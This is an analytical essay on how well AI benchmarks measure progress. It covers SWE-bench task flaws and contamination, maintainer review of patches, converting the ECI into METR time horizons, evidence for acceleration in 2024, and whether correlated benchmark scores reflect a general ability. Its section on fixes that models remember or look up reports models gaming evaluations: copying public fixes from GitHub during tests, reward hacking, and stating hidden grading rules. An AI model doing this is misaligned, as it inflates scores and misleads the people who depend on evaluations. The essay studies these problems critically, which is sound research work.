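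Flaws of this kind make progress look slower as scores approach the maximum. If the 82 problems were truly impossible, the highest achievable score would be 83.6%. OpenAI noted that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before its audit, a logit gain of 0.35. As shares of 83.6%, those scores are 90% and 97%, a logit gain of 1.25. The apparent slowdown could therefore have been rapid progress towards a lower maximum score.

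Yet Opus 5 later reached 97.0%, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed problems. A model can pass a test that requires an unstated function name by guessing the name the maintainer chose or by reproducing the fix from its training data.

After the February audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. In July 2026 it published an audit of Pro and withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents with access to the code investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. Five engineers separately reviewed each of the flagged tasks, and by their labels 249 were broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the full set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

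Some broken tasks in Pro raise scores because their tests cover so little of the requested change that an incomplete fix passes. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of Pro's tasks. A best score of 80.3% is therefore possible even with 30% of the tasks broken.

A repair of Pro in October 2026 gives direct evidence that faulty tasks had been holding scores down. Dan and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI, repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. Where an instruction omitted something that the tests required, they added it to the instruction rather than rewriting the tests. An engineer who had not seen the original fix then had to solve the task from the new text. In a sample of 27 tasks with repaired instructions, every tested system had failed 18 before the repair. All the frontier systems now solve 15 of those 18. Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the full repaired set.

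### Fixes that models remember or look up

Contamination makes a trend steeper if it helps newer models more than older ones. OpenAI tested for contamination by using GPT-5 to prompt three other models for up to 15 turns per problem, looking for details that could only have come from training. When given only the ID of the Django username problem, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the description and the exact fix. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 also reproduced fixes. On SWE-bench Pro, the same method found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

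Reciting a fix on request does not prove that a model relied on memory when it solved the problem. But OpenAI found more direct signs of this in GPT-5.2, which solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered nearly impossible. In one of them, the model mentioned in its reasoning a parameter that the tests required but the description did not, and it recalled roughly which version of Django had introduced the parameter.

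*BenchChecker* (2026) estimates how much contamination affects scores. Excluding the problems it classed as contaminated lowered the scores of the ten leading entries on Verified by up to 11.8% of their value. The drop was below 10% on problems estimated to take under an hour and above 20% on those estimated to take one to four hours. Memorization therefore seems to help most on the longer problems, which best separate recent models. However, the scores may also have dropped because the excluded problems were easier to begin with.

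Models can also find a fix during the test. A model with internet access may be able to look up the public fix, and some test environments included later versions of the project's code that could contain it. Dan and colleagues report that one frontier model copied fixes from GitHub on 351 of the Pro tasks it solved, and that it still solved only 237 of those tasks after they blocked the site. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study by the coding company Cursor, Jain found that blocking such sources lowered the Pro score of Claude Opus 4.6 by less than 1 point but that of the later Opus 4.8 by 14 points.

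That difference would steepen a trend. If every model gained 10 points from leaked answers, the scores would be too high but the slope would not change. By Jain's figures, roughly 13 points of any rise from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 came from retrieving answers. Jain saw smaller gaps for OpenAI's models, so the size of the effect depends on which developer has the leading model.

Newer benchmarks show signs of the same pattern. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for cases on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, where a model stated a hidden grading rule that nothing in the task revealed. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 did so on 1 of 63 tasks, and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did so on 9. The paper also compared scores on 89 tasks from DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, with scores on slightly altered versions. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0% on the altered tasks, and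 DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of the alterations may have made the tasks harder, which would lower scores even without memorisation.

### Patches that maintainers would accept

A patch can pass its tests legitimately and still be poor work. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches for 95 problems. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch into the project, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

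The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and accepted only 68% of them, although their projects had merged all 47. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automated grader (standard error 2.7). Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke other code or failed to fix the issue. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of better work, since they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would revise the patch after review.

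The evidence that the two scores rise at different rates is weaker. The adjusted maintainer score rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the grader's score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only models that were the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with no difference. The oldest model in the study passed the tests on 30 of the 95 problems and the newest on 63, a rise of roughly 28 points a year. Even if the 9.6-point estimate is right, the share of work that maintainers would accept rose about two-thirds as fast as the benchmark score.

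Some improvement also did not show up in the grader's scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on 63 problems, only three more than Claude Opus 4, but the maintainers found fewer quality faults in its code.

METR's study and OpenAI's audit seem to disagree about faulty tests because they examined different things. OpenAI selected problems that a strong model kept failing and asked whether the tests could reject a correct fix. METR's maintainers reviewed particular patches, including 31 that had failed the tests. Those 31 covered 27 problems, and the maintainers found a valid patch for only one problem. A faulty test can lower a model's score only when the model writes a correct patch, and nearly all of these patches were wrong. The same flaws can therefore have almost no effect on a weak model's score but account for most of a strong model's failures.

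### Fresh problems and newer benchmarks

The simplest protection against contamination is to use issues that are newer than the models. SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench collect new issues continuously, and *SWE-rebench* (2025) describes running every model in the same harness. AI Radar reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 51.7% on 48 tasks from January 2026. AI Productivity reported that it scored 65.3% on the next set, which had issues from January and February. Both scores are well below the 78.2% that Vals AI measured on SWE-bench Verified.

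Contamination cannot explain the difference between the two SWE-rebench results, because both sets were new. SWE-rebench had changed its harness rules between the two results, the tasks were different, and with only 48 tasks, chance alone could move a score by about 7 points. For the same reasons, the gap between these scores and 78.2% does not measure contamination. Fresh sets are good for comparing models tested on the same tasks, but they show a trend only if someone also runs the older models on the new tasks.

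On Verified, the curve is most informative in the middle, from about a third of the problems solved in mid-2024 to somewhat under 80% in early 2026. At the low end, Claude 2's 1.96% represents only about 45 solved problems in a very different harness. Above 80%, a model gains mainly by passing problems that earlier models failed, and many of those have faulty tests or fixes that the model may have seen. In the middle, most of the available problems are sound, and METR's maintainers saw real improvement over much of the same period. Models got better at making small, well-described repairs to well-known Python projects. Contamination affects this range too, so the rate of improvement is less certain than the direction.

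Frontier models no longer score in that middle range on most SWE-bench versions. Vals AI has stopped running Verified on new models. Dan and colleagues selected 51 especially hard tasks from their repaired version of Pro, but Opus 5 solves 98% of these as well, and the tasks do not separate the top four systems. Their protocol prevents models from looking up fixes during the test but cannot remove what the models learned in training.

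Senior SWE-bench, from the data company Snorkel AI, still left room for higher scores in July 2026. It scores code quality as well as whether the patch works. On the working-patch score alone, Snorkel AI (2026) reported 62.1% for Claude Opus 5, a 40% relative improvement over Opus 4.8, which implies about 44% for the older model. The two models are about 18 points apart on this score, compared with 8 points on SWE-bench Verified.

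## Do the index and the software measures show the same pace of progress?

To compare the pace of the ECI with that of METR's time horizon, an analyst must first convert index points into hours. Ho and colleagues estimated this conversion using the roughly 26 models that had both an index score and a measured horizon.

### Converting index points into hours

They chose about 60% of these models at random and fitted a straight line from the index score to the logarithm of the horizon. They then used the line to predict the horizons of the other 40%. The fitted line was:

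horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 · C − 4.58)

Here C is a model's capability on the original scale, before Epoch AI rescaled it to ECI points. The horizon doubles whenever C rises by ln(2) / 3.69, or about 0.19. That is about 4.5 ECI points, close to Epoch's rough estimate of 5 points per doubling.

The index predicted horizons well, with an R² of 0.85. Single benchmarks had a lower median R² of 0.62, based on the 18 that shared at least five models with METR's data. The other 20 shared fewer than five. GPQA Diamond, which contains difficult science questions, reached 0.75. FrontierMath, which contains advanced mathematics problems, reached 0.97, but with only about ten models, such a high value can easily arise by chance.

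SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², which is surprising for a test of software work. The formula for R² explains how this can happen:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

An R² of zero means the predictions were no better than predicting the test group's average for every model in it. A negative R² means they were worse, which can happen when a line fitted to one group of models is used to predict another. Even fairly good predictions can have a negative R² if the test group is small and its models are alike.

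Suppose a line predicts horizons that are 1.5 times too long for each of four models. If their true horizons are 5, 20, 60 and 240 minutes, R² on the logarithmic scale is 0.92. If their true horizons are 60, 80, 90 and 110 minutes, R² is −2.4. The errors are the same size, but the second group's horizons are so close together that guessing their average would be more accurate than using the line. The negative R² for SWE-bench Verified therefore shows only that this small set of models gave no usable conversion between its scores and horizons, which could still be related.

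Applying the formula to individual models shows how far off the index's conversion can be. The measured horizons below are METR's, from the data Epoch AI published with its analysis of the ECI trend. The line may have been fitted to data from some of these models, so this is not an independent test.

| Model | Index score (C) | Predicted horizon | Measured horizon | Measured ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
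| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 5 minutes | 1.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 | 8 minutes | 19 minutes | 2.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 56 minutes | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 minutes | 86 minutes | 2.0 |
| o1 | 2.28 | 46 minutes | 39 minutes | 0.8 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 91 minutes | 0.8 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 137 minutes | 0.8 |

All three Claude models had longer horizons than their index scores implied, and OpenAI's three reasoning models had shorter ones. Claude Opus 4 and o1 had almost the same index score, but Opus 4's horizon was more than twice as long. This fits the pattern that Claude models tend to be better at coding than at other things. Test settings may explain part of the gap, because the index scores for OpenAI's reasoning models are from high reasoning effort, while METR ran them at medium.

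If each developer's models deviate from the line in their own way, the conversion should work better within one company. AB Statistical Consulting's *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* found that it did. Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, which adds internal benchmarks to the public ones. The post fitted METR's horizons to scores read off a chart, with an R² above 0.99 for the 50% horizon. The R² measures how well the line fits the models used to estimate it, which is a weaker test than predicting models left out of the fit.

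The same line implied 50% horizons of 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7 and 40.3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR could not check the Mythos figure because the longest task it had would take a person 30 hours. The implied 80% horizons, 2.6 and 5.5 hours, were short enough to measure.

### The average pace

A conversion rate turns a slope in ECI points per year into a doubling time. At 5 points per doubling, a slope of 10 points a year means one doubling every six months. The first two rows of the table use this conversion rate on the slopes that Epoch AI found before and after its breakpoint in April 2024. The other rows give doubling times that METR (2026) fitted directly to horizons.

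| Measure | Period | Slope | Doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, converted | December 2021 to April 2024 | 8.3 points a year | 219 days |
| ECI, converted | April 2024 to December 2025 | 15.5 points a year | 118 days |
| METR | since 2019 | – | 196 days |
| METR | since 2023 | – | 131 days |
| METR | since 2024 | – | 89 days |

Both measures show faster growth in the later period, and their doubling times are similar. But the doubling times cover different periods, so they match less closely than they seem to. METR's figure of 196 days covers its whole series, including the faster recent years, so its doubling time before 2024 must have been longer. The series also mixes old and new measurements, because METR kept its old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of re-measuring them on its enlarged task suite.

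The conversion rate also weakens the comparison. Epoch fitted it to models that appear in both trends, which makes the two average slopes roughly agree. An analyst could fit a similar rate between ECI points and anything else that doubled fairly steadily over these years, such as an AI company's revenue, and the average paces would agree just as well. A better test is whether the same rate holds in different parts of the period, which the fitting does not guarantee.

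Comparing only OpenAI's models gives a rough version of this test without mixing developers. The figures below come from the scores and horizons in Epoch's published data.

| Interval | Days | ECI gain | Horizon | ECI points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to o1-preview | 548 | 9.4 | 5.4 to 22 minutes | 4.6 |
| o1-preview to o1 | 96 | 7.0 | 22 to 39 minutes | 8.6 |
| o1 to GPT-5 | 233 | 7.7 | 39 to 137 minutes | 4.3 |
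| Whole period | 877 | 24.2 | 5.4 to 137 minutes | 5.2 |

Over the whole period, the index gained close to Epoch's 5 points per doubling, and the rates for the first and last intervals were fairly close to that. But from o1-preview to o1, the index gained almost twice as many points per doubling. That could be noise, because the 90% interval for o1-preview's ECI runs from about 130 to 140. It could also reflect the different effort settings for o1.

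Fithian's re-analysis of METR's tasks found that difficulty hardly rises as task length goes from 2 to 30 minutes. If so, the index should rise by fewer points per doubling in the first interval than in the last. These models show no such difference, but their scores are too uncertain to rule it out.

SWE-bench Verified shows much faster progress than METR's tasks when measured on the same scale. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to it, using annotators' estimates of how long each problem would take instead of measured human times. The resulting time horizon doubled in less than three months, compared with about seven months on METR's tasks over the full period and about four months in 2024.

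Their explanation was that the annotators had estimated times for engineers who already knew the code, which understates how long other engineers would need, especially on the easiest problems. Understating the easiest problems most would exaggerate growth. Suppose the best model's horizon rises from 30 minutes to two hours in a year, which is two doublings. If annotators label the 30-minute problems as 7.5-minute problems but label the two-hour ones correctly, the horizon appears to double four times, from 7.5 minutes to two hours, and the apparent doubling time is three months instead of six.

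The few problems METR timed itself fit this explanation, since three of the four labelled as taking under 15 minutes took much longer. SWE-bench Verified also has faulty tests and contamination, which affect its scores. The difference in pace is therefore poor evidence that models improved faster at repairing code than at METR's tasks, but it shows that two software measures can give very different doubling times even with the same formula.

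### Two breakpoints in 2024

A common progress curve also requires the measures to speed up at the same time and by the same factor. To look for a change in the ECI's pace, Epoch AI took 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 that had the best score at release. It fitted two straight lines that met at a breakpoint and tried 5,000 possible dates for that point. The date with the smallest squared errors was 8 April 2024.

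The slope after that date was 1.85 times the slope before it. Epoch estimated the uncertainty by resampling the models 2,000 times and repeating the fit each time. The 90% interval for the ratio ran from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024. Two lines also beat a single line in 90% of the resampled datasets on one standard criterion that penalises extra parameters, and in about 80% on another. The evidence for a speed-up is fairly good, but the date is uncertain by more than a year.

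For METR's time horizon, Epoch AI put the breakpoint in October 2024 and the speed-up at 40%. October is outside the interval for the ECI's breakpoint, but that may not mean there were two separate events, because Epoch gave no interval for the METR date and METR had measured few models in those months. According to Epoch, METR also used a slightly modified harness for o1-preview and o1, two of the models closest to the break.

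The fitting method could also explain the gap. The two fitted lines have to meet, so they cannot represent a sudden jump. If the index jumped when the first reasoning models arrived in September 2024 and then rose faster, the lines would meet before the jump. With slopes of 6 and 14 points a year, a jump of 3.5 points would make them meet about five months earlier, in April.

The best score did jump by at least that much. In Epoch AI's later table, it rose from 130.0 in June 2024 to 136.6 on 12 September, when OpenAI released o1-mini. Growth at 6 points a year would account for only about 1.4 of those 6.6 points. An April breakpoint is therefore compatible with a change that began in September.

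The same table suggests another reason to doubt the April date. Epoch's breakpoint analysis used a single entry for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated May 2024 with a score of 132.3. The later table lists two versions, one from May at 127.2 and one from September at 132.7. If the 132.3 score belongs to the September version, the best score rose less in spring 2024 than Epoch assumed, and a new fit would probably put the break later.

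METR's horizons show no comparable jump. OpenAI's o1-preview was about 5 ECI points ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a lead that should have doubled the horizon. METR measured 22 minutes for o1-preview and 19 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both with wide intervals. The horizon grew faster afterwards, with o1 and o3.

Reasoning models could therefore have caused both accelerations, affecting the index immediately and the horizon more gradually. The accelerations would then be one event in a loose sense, but if both measures strictly followed a common curve, the horizon should have jumped when the index did.

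The size of the speed-up also does not settle whether the index and the software measures show the same pace of progress. Epoch's estimate of 40% for the horizon is within the interval for the ECI, whose lower end is 30%. Kwa and colleagues had suggested a larger speed-up of 75%, with the doubling time falling from about seven months to about four. Ho and colleagues considered this consistent with the 95% they found on an earlier version of the index. When they added data from before 2023, their estimate fell to about 70% and the break moved to mid-2024.

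Ho and colleagues also tested how often their method finds an acceleration that isn't there. They generated artificial models and benchmarks from trends they chose, kept only some of the scores, and ran the fit on those. The method reported an acceleration when the ratio of the two slopes passed a threshold. When capabilities did start growing twice as fast, it usually detected the change within two or three months at moderate noise levels. But when the artificial trend had no acceleration, the method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the data.

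With that error rate, a single detection is weak evidence. Suppose acceleration and steady growth are equally likely beforehand, and the method always detects a real acceleration. A detection then raises the probability of acceleration from 50% to 72%. If a second measure had the same error rate and its errors were independent of the first measure's, a detection on both would raise the probability to 87%. If the same errors affected both measures, the second detection would add little.

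These figures illustrate the problem but do not apply directly to the 2024 finding. The 38% applies to an automatic alarm that Ho and colleagues designed to monitor new data, whereas Epoch compared one line with two on a fixed set of past models. In the real data, the ratio was 1.95, just below the alarm's threshold of 2. Ho and colleagues recommend treating the alarm as a reason to investigate further, alongside other evidence.

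### Acceleration on four measures

In April 2026 Epoch AI published a stronger test of how well different curves would have predicted later models' results. It covered the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon on the enlarged suite, and two measures that Epoch built. One used individual questions from several mathematics benchmarks, and the other used results on WeirdML V2, a version of the machine-learning benchmark that is also one of the ECI's inputs.

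Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, and another was a line that could change slope once. A third fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, and these lines could differ in height and slope. The other five bent upwards to different degrees, from slight acceleration to a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

A flexible curve can match past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch used expanding-window validation. It fitted each curve to the models released up to a given date and measured how far the curve's predictions were from the results of later models, then repeated this with one more observation added each time. The first window ended in June 2024 for the ECI and in January 2024 for the time horizon. Epoch ranked the curves mainly by their errors up to six months ahead. It also tried different ways of selecting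 models, in case more frequent releases had made progress look faster. Its main conclusions held.

The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a straight line from 2023. Across the three, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started higher and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models.

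This is better evidence for a shared change of pace than the two breakpoint dates, because the same division between models worked on three measures and the speed-ups were similar in size. It also allows for the jump that joined lines cannot represent. But several of the upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, and these imply very different futures. Epoch concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

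The label "reasoning model" also covers several changes that happened within a few months of one another. Developers used more reinforcement learning, and models began to use more computation when answering. The study cannot separate their effects. The three measures are also not fully independent, because the mathematics index uses benchmarks that contribute to the ECI.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its progress best. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions. If so, the faster pace on the other measures may be partly specific to the kinds of task developers train on. Epoch makes a similar point about those measures, which lean heavily towards verifiable programming and mathematics tasks.

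However, WeirdML V2 had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Its first window also ended in January 2025, four months after those models appeared, so most of the test concerned models from after the change. The test could have missed a moderate acceleration. The result is still a reason for caution about the ECI, because an index can speed up even if some of the abilities that contribute to it do not.

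### The pace since then

Epoch AI's latest ECI trend, 14 points a year since September 2024, is close to the earlier one. If the horizon doubles with every 5 points, it doubles every 130 days at that rate, compared with every 304 days at the 6 points a year of non-reasoning models.

The frontier models in Epoch's table show little sign of a further change in pace. The best score rose at 12.6 points a year from o1 in December 2024 to GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, and at 15.0 points a year from then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The 90% intervals around recent scores extend two to three points in each direction, enough to explain the difference over such short periods. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the lead on the index, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and Epoch has changed to its Bayesian method.

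A comparable update is hard to obtain for the time horizon. In a February 2026 progress report, METR (2026) described its enlarged suite as nearly saturated, only weeks after releasing it. METR also says on its results page that it has limited capacity and skips some releases. A model that leads the index may therefore have no measured horizon.

Where both measures were available in early 2026, they roughly agreed. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 5 ECI points higher than Opus 4.5, which implies one doubling of the time horizon. METR's estimate of that horizon rose from about five hours to about twelve, slightly more than one doubling, but the interval for Opus 4.6 is wide enough to fit anything from no growth to more than three doublings. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd judged that Opus 4.6 was slightly above METR's trend at 50% success and on or slightly below it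 at 80%. He thought it was too early to say whether a new acceleration had begun.

The two trends still differ enough to affect a forecast. METR's time horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024, while the ECI's pace since September 2024 converts to a doubling every 130 days. Over two years, the horizon would grow nearly 300-fold at METR's pace and about 49-fold at the ECI's. The gap would disappear if each doubling corresponded to 3.4 ECI points instead of 5. To learn whether the conversion rate has changed that much, researchers need tasks long enough to measure the newest models' horizons.

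## Why do scores on different benchmarks rise together?

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, even when they test quite different things. The rough agreement between the ECI and the time horizon is one example. Epoch AI measured this pattern with rank correlations, which compare how two benchmarks order the same models. A value of 1 means the orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Ranks are useful here because saturation compresses the scores at the top of a benchmark but mostly preserves their order.

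The median correlation across all pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. Epoch also sorted the benchmarks into four categories: mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. How models rank on a mathematics benchmark therefore predicts how they rank on a coding benchmark nearly as well as a second coding benchmark would.

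Epoch AI gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 elsewhere, including in its newsletter. Either number gives more than a hundred pairs, but some pairs may have only five models in common. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would show a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time by chance. The medians are therefore more reliable than the figure for any one pair.

The ECI correlates even more strongly with these benchmarks, with a median of 0.90 and a range from 0.46 to 0.96. This is weak evidence of a common ability, because Epoch calculates the ECI from the same benchmarks.

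### Release date as a common cause

Two scores can correlate strongly just because both rise over time. Suppose developers release models at a steady rate over several years, and the average score on each of two benchmarks rises by one unit in that time. Individual models scatter around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a model's luck on one benchmark has nothing to do with its luck on the other. The trend then has a variance of 1/12, or about 0.083, and the scatter adds 0.01. The two benchmarks have only the trend in common, so

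correlation = 0.083 / (0.083 + 0.01) = 0.89

Models from a single fifth of the period differ much less in date, so the trend's variance among them is only 0.0033 and the correlation between their scores falls to 0.25. Subtracting the trend from every score reduces the correlation to zero.

The last column of the table adds a real common ability, which accounts for half of the scatter's variance on both benchmarks.

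| Models compared | No common ability | With a common ability |
|---|---|---|
| Whole period | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| One fifth of the period | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Whole period, trend subtracted | 0 | 0.50 |

The two cases look almost the same over the whole period. An analyst can tell them apart only by comparing models of similar age or removing the effect of date.

Unrelated quantities can appear correlated when both trend or drift over time, a problem known long before AI. In a 1926 paper on "nonsense-correlations", the statistician Udny Yule reported a correlation of 0.95 between the death rate in England and Wales and the share of marriages that took place in the Church of England. Both had fallen over the same decades. In 1974 the economists Clive Granger and Paul Newbold simulated pairs of unrelated random walks, which are series that drift by adding up random steps. A standard significance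 test wrongly indicated a relationship about three times in four.

Epoch gives a similar warning about its own figures. Its data on METR's time horizon run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test will rank models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

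The index's success in predicting time horizons has the same weakness. Across seven models (GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5), the index score accounts for about 91% of the variation in the logarithm of the measured horizon, but release date alone accounts for about 97%. Release date does unusually well here because all seven models were at or near the frontier when they came out, and the sample is very small. Still, predicting horizons well over several years does not show that the index and the horizon measure the same ability.

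### The general factor

Researchers often summarise a table of correlations with principal component analysis (PCA). They put every benchmark on a common scale and then compute the first component, which is the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. When the first component accounts for much of the variation in scores and gives every benchmark a positive weight, it is a general factor.

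In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Burnham (2025) ran this analysis on the data behind the ECI. He kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and filled in missing scores from the five most similar models. The first component explained about half of the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, with 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, 0.29 for Aider Polyglot, 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified and 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Filling in scores this way may make the data look slightly more orderly than they are.

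A general factor adds less to the correlations than it may seem to. If k benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, the first component's share of the variance is

share = (1 + (k − 1) · r) / k

If ten benchmarks measured no common ability, but their scores all correlated at 0.89 only because they all rose over time, the first principal component would still explain 90% of the variance. This component would reflect only the models' release dates, yet its weights would all be positive, as they always are when all the correlations are positive.

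### Taking out date and size

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) checked how much of the general factor remains after removing the effect of release date. He used the scores of 19 models on five tests covering general knowledge, science, competition mathematics, school arithmetic and short programming tasks. For each test, he fitted a straight line predicting score from release date, then subtracted it from the scores. The first component explained 90% of the variance in the original scores and 77% of the variance in what remained.

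The average correlation between the five tests was still 0.71 after the subtraction. Krakauer compares this with 0.82, but that figure seems to be the average for a different set of eight tests. By the formula above, a 90% share implies an average of about 0.88 for these five. Even 0.71 may be too high, because subtracting a straight line doesn't remove all of the trend when scores flatten near a ceiling.

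In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) controlled for model size, using scores from 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning and language puzzles. He predicted each task's scores from the models' parameter counts (the number of values that training adjusts), then correlated the prediction errors across tasks. The average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

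Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor is largely a proxy for model size. He used factor analysis, which resembles PCA but separates what the tests have in common from what is specific to each one, including measurement error. In the standard version, one factor accounted for 72% of the common variance. In his preferred version, which includes model size and converts the scores to logits, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. Converting the scores without including size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%. The dominant factor therefore broke up because of the logit conversion, and including size had little effect.

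*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) studied more recent models, using scores from Artificial Analysis's leaderboard in July 2026. The main sample had 96 configurations, each one model at one reasoning setting, with scores on 12 benchmarks. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the first factor. Removing the effect of date reduced that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the change ran from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. With only one configuration per model, the share fell by 24 points.

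Zhu also tried to remove the effect of training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, for the 58 models where it is known. Removing the effect of date alone lowered the first factor's share by 16.5 percentage points, but removing date and compute together lowered it by only 9.3. Zhu attributes this to overlap between the two predictors, since later models are also larger. With so few models, the difference could also be noise.

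Date and size inflate the correlations but do not fully explain them. Among models of similar age, one that is better at mathematics still tends to be better at coding. Adjusting for date also removes real progress, along with everything else that changed over time. A low correlation after the adjustment would therefore show only that, among models of the same age, a higher score on one test does not reliably go with a higher score on another. It would not show that there had been no progress.

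### Claude's profile

Burnham also used parallel analysis, which compares the sizes of the components with those from random data of the same shape. Only the first component was clearly larger than chance would produce, and the second was borderline.

The second component had positive weights on benchmarks that test computer tasks, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35). It had negative weights on VideoMME (−0.35), which has questions about videos, the visual puzzles of VPCT (−0.28), and the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). A model with a high score on this component is therefore better at computer tasks, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than expected from its general level.

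The five models with the highest scores on this component were all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5. One of Burnham's colleagues noticed this pattern, and Burnham named the component "Claudiness". He thinks Anthropic made its models this way on purpose, since the profile fits the company's public focus on coding agents.

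Later data support the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compared Claude models' software and mathematics indices with their general ECI. Most generations scored above their general ECI on software, and recent ones still do. Most scored below it on mathematics, but that gap may be closing, because Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general ECI.

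This profile can distort comparisons of trends. If Anthropic takes the lead on a software measure from a company whose models perform more evenly across benchmarks, the best software score can jump while the best ECI score barely moves. Software progress would seem to have sped up, although part of the jump would come only from the change in which company leads.

### Why studies find different numbers of factors

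Other studies of benchmark scores disagree about how many factors there are. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, also kept three, for general ability, reasoning and programming. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one. Ilić and Gignac found a general factor in an earlier study, although according to Kearns their final model also had a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge.

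| Study | Models | Tests | Factors or components kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 1 general, 1 smaller |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | 8 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 5 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 1 |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 1 |

Part of the disagreement comes from the rule for deciding how many factors to keep. According to Zhu, Maimon and colleagues used Kaiser's rule together with a threshold for the total variance explained. Kaiser's rule keeps every factor that accounts for more variance than one average test. In purely random data with 60 models and 44 tests, more than a dozen factors would pass this rule, so finding eight factors with it is weak evidence that there are eight abilities.

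Parallel analysis is stricter, but it can miss small factors when there are few models. In Zhu's sample of 96, a second factor needed an eigenvalue (a measure of its size) above 1.57 to stand out from noise, and the observed value was 0.91. With 4,395 models, Kearns could detect much smaller factors, and the same method suggested five. A study may therefore find only one factor because it has too few models to detect a second. The two one-factor results, from 96 and 156 models, both use Artificial Analysis's data, so they are not independent confirmations.

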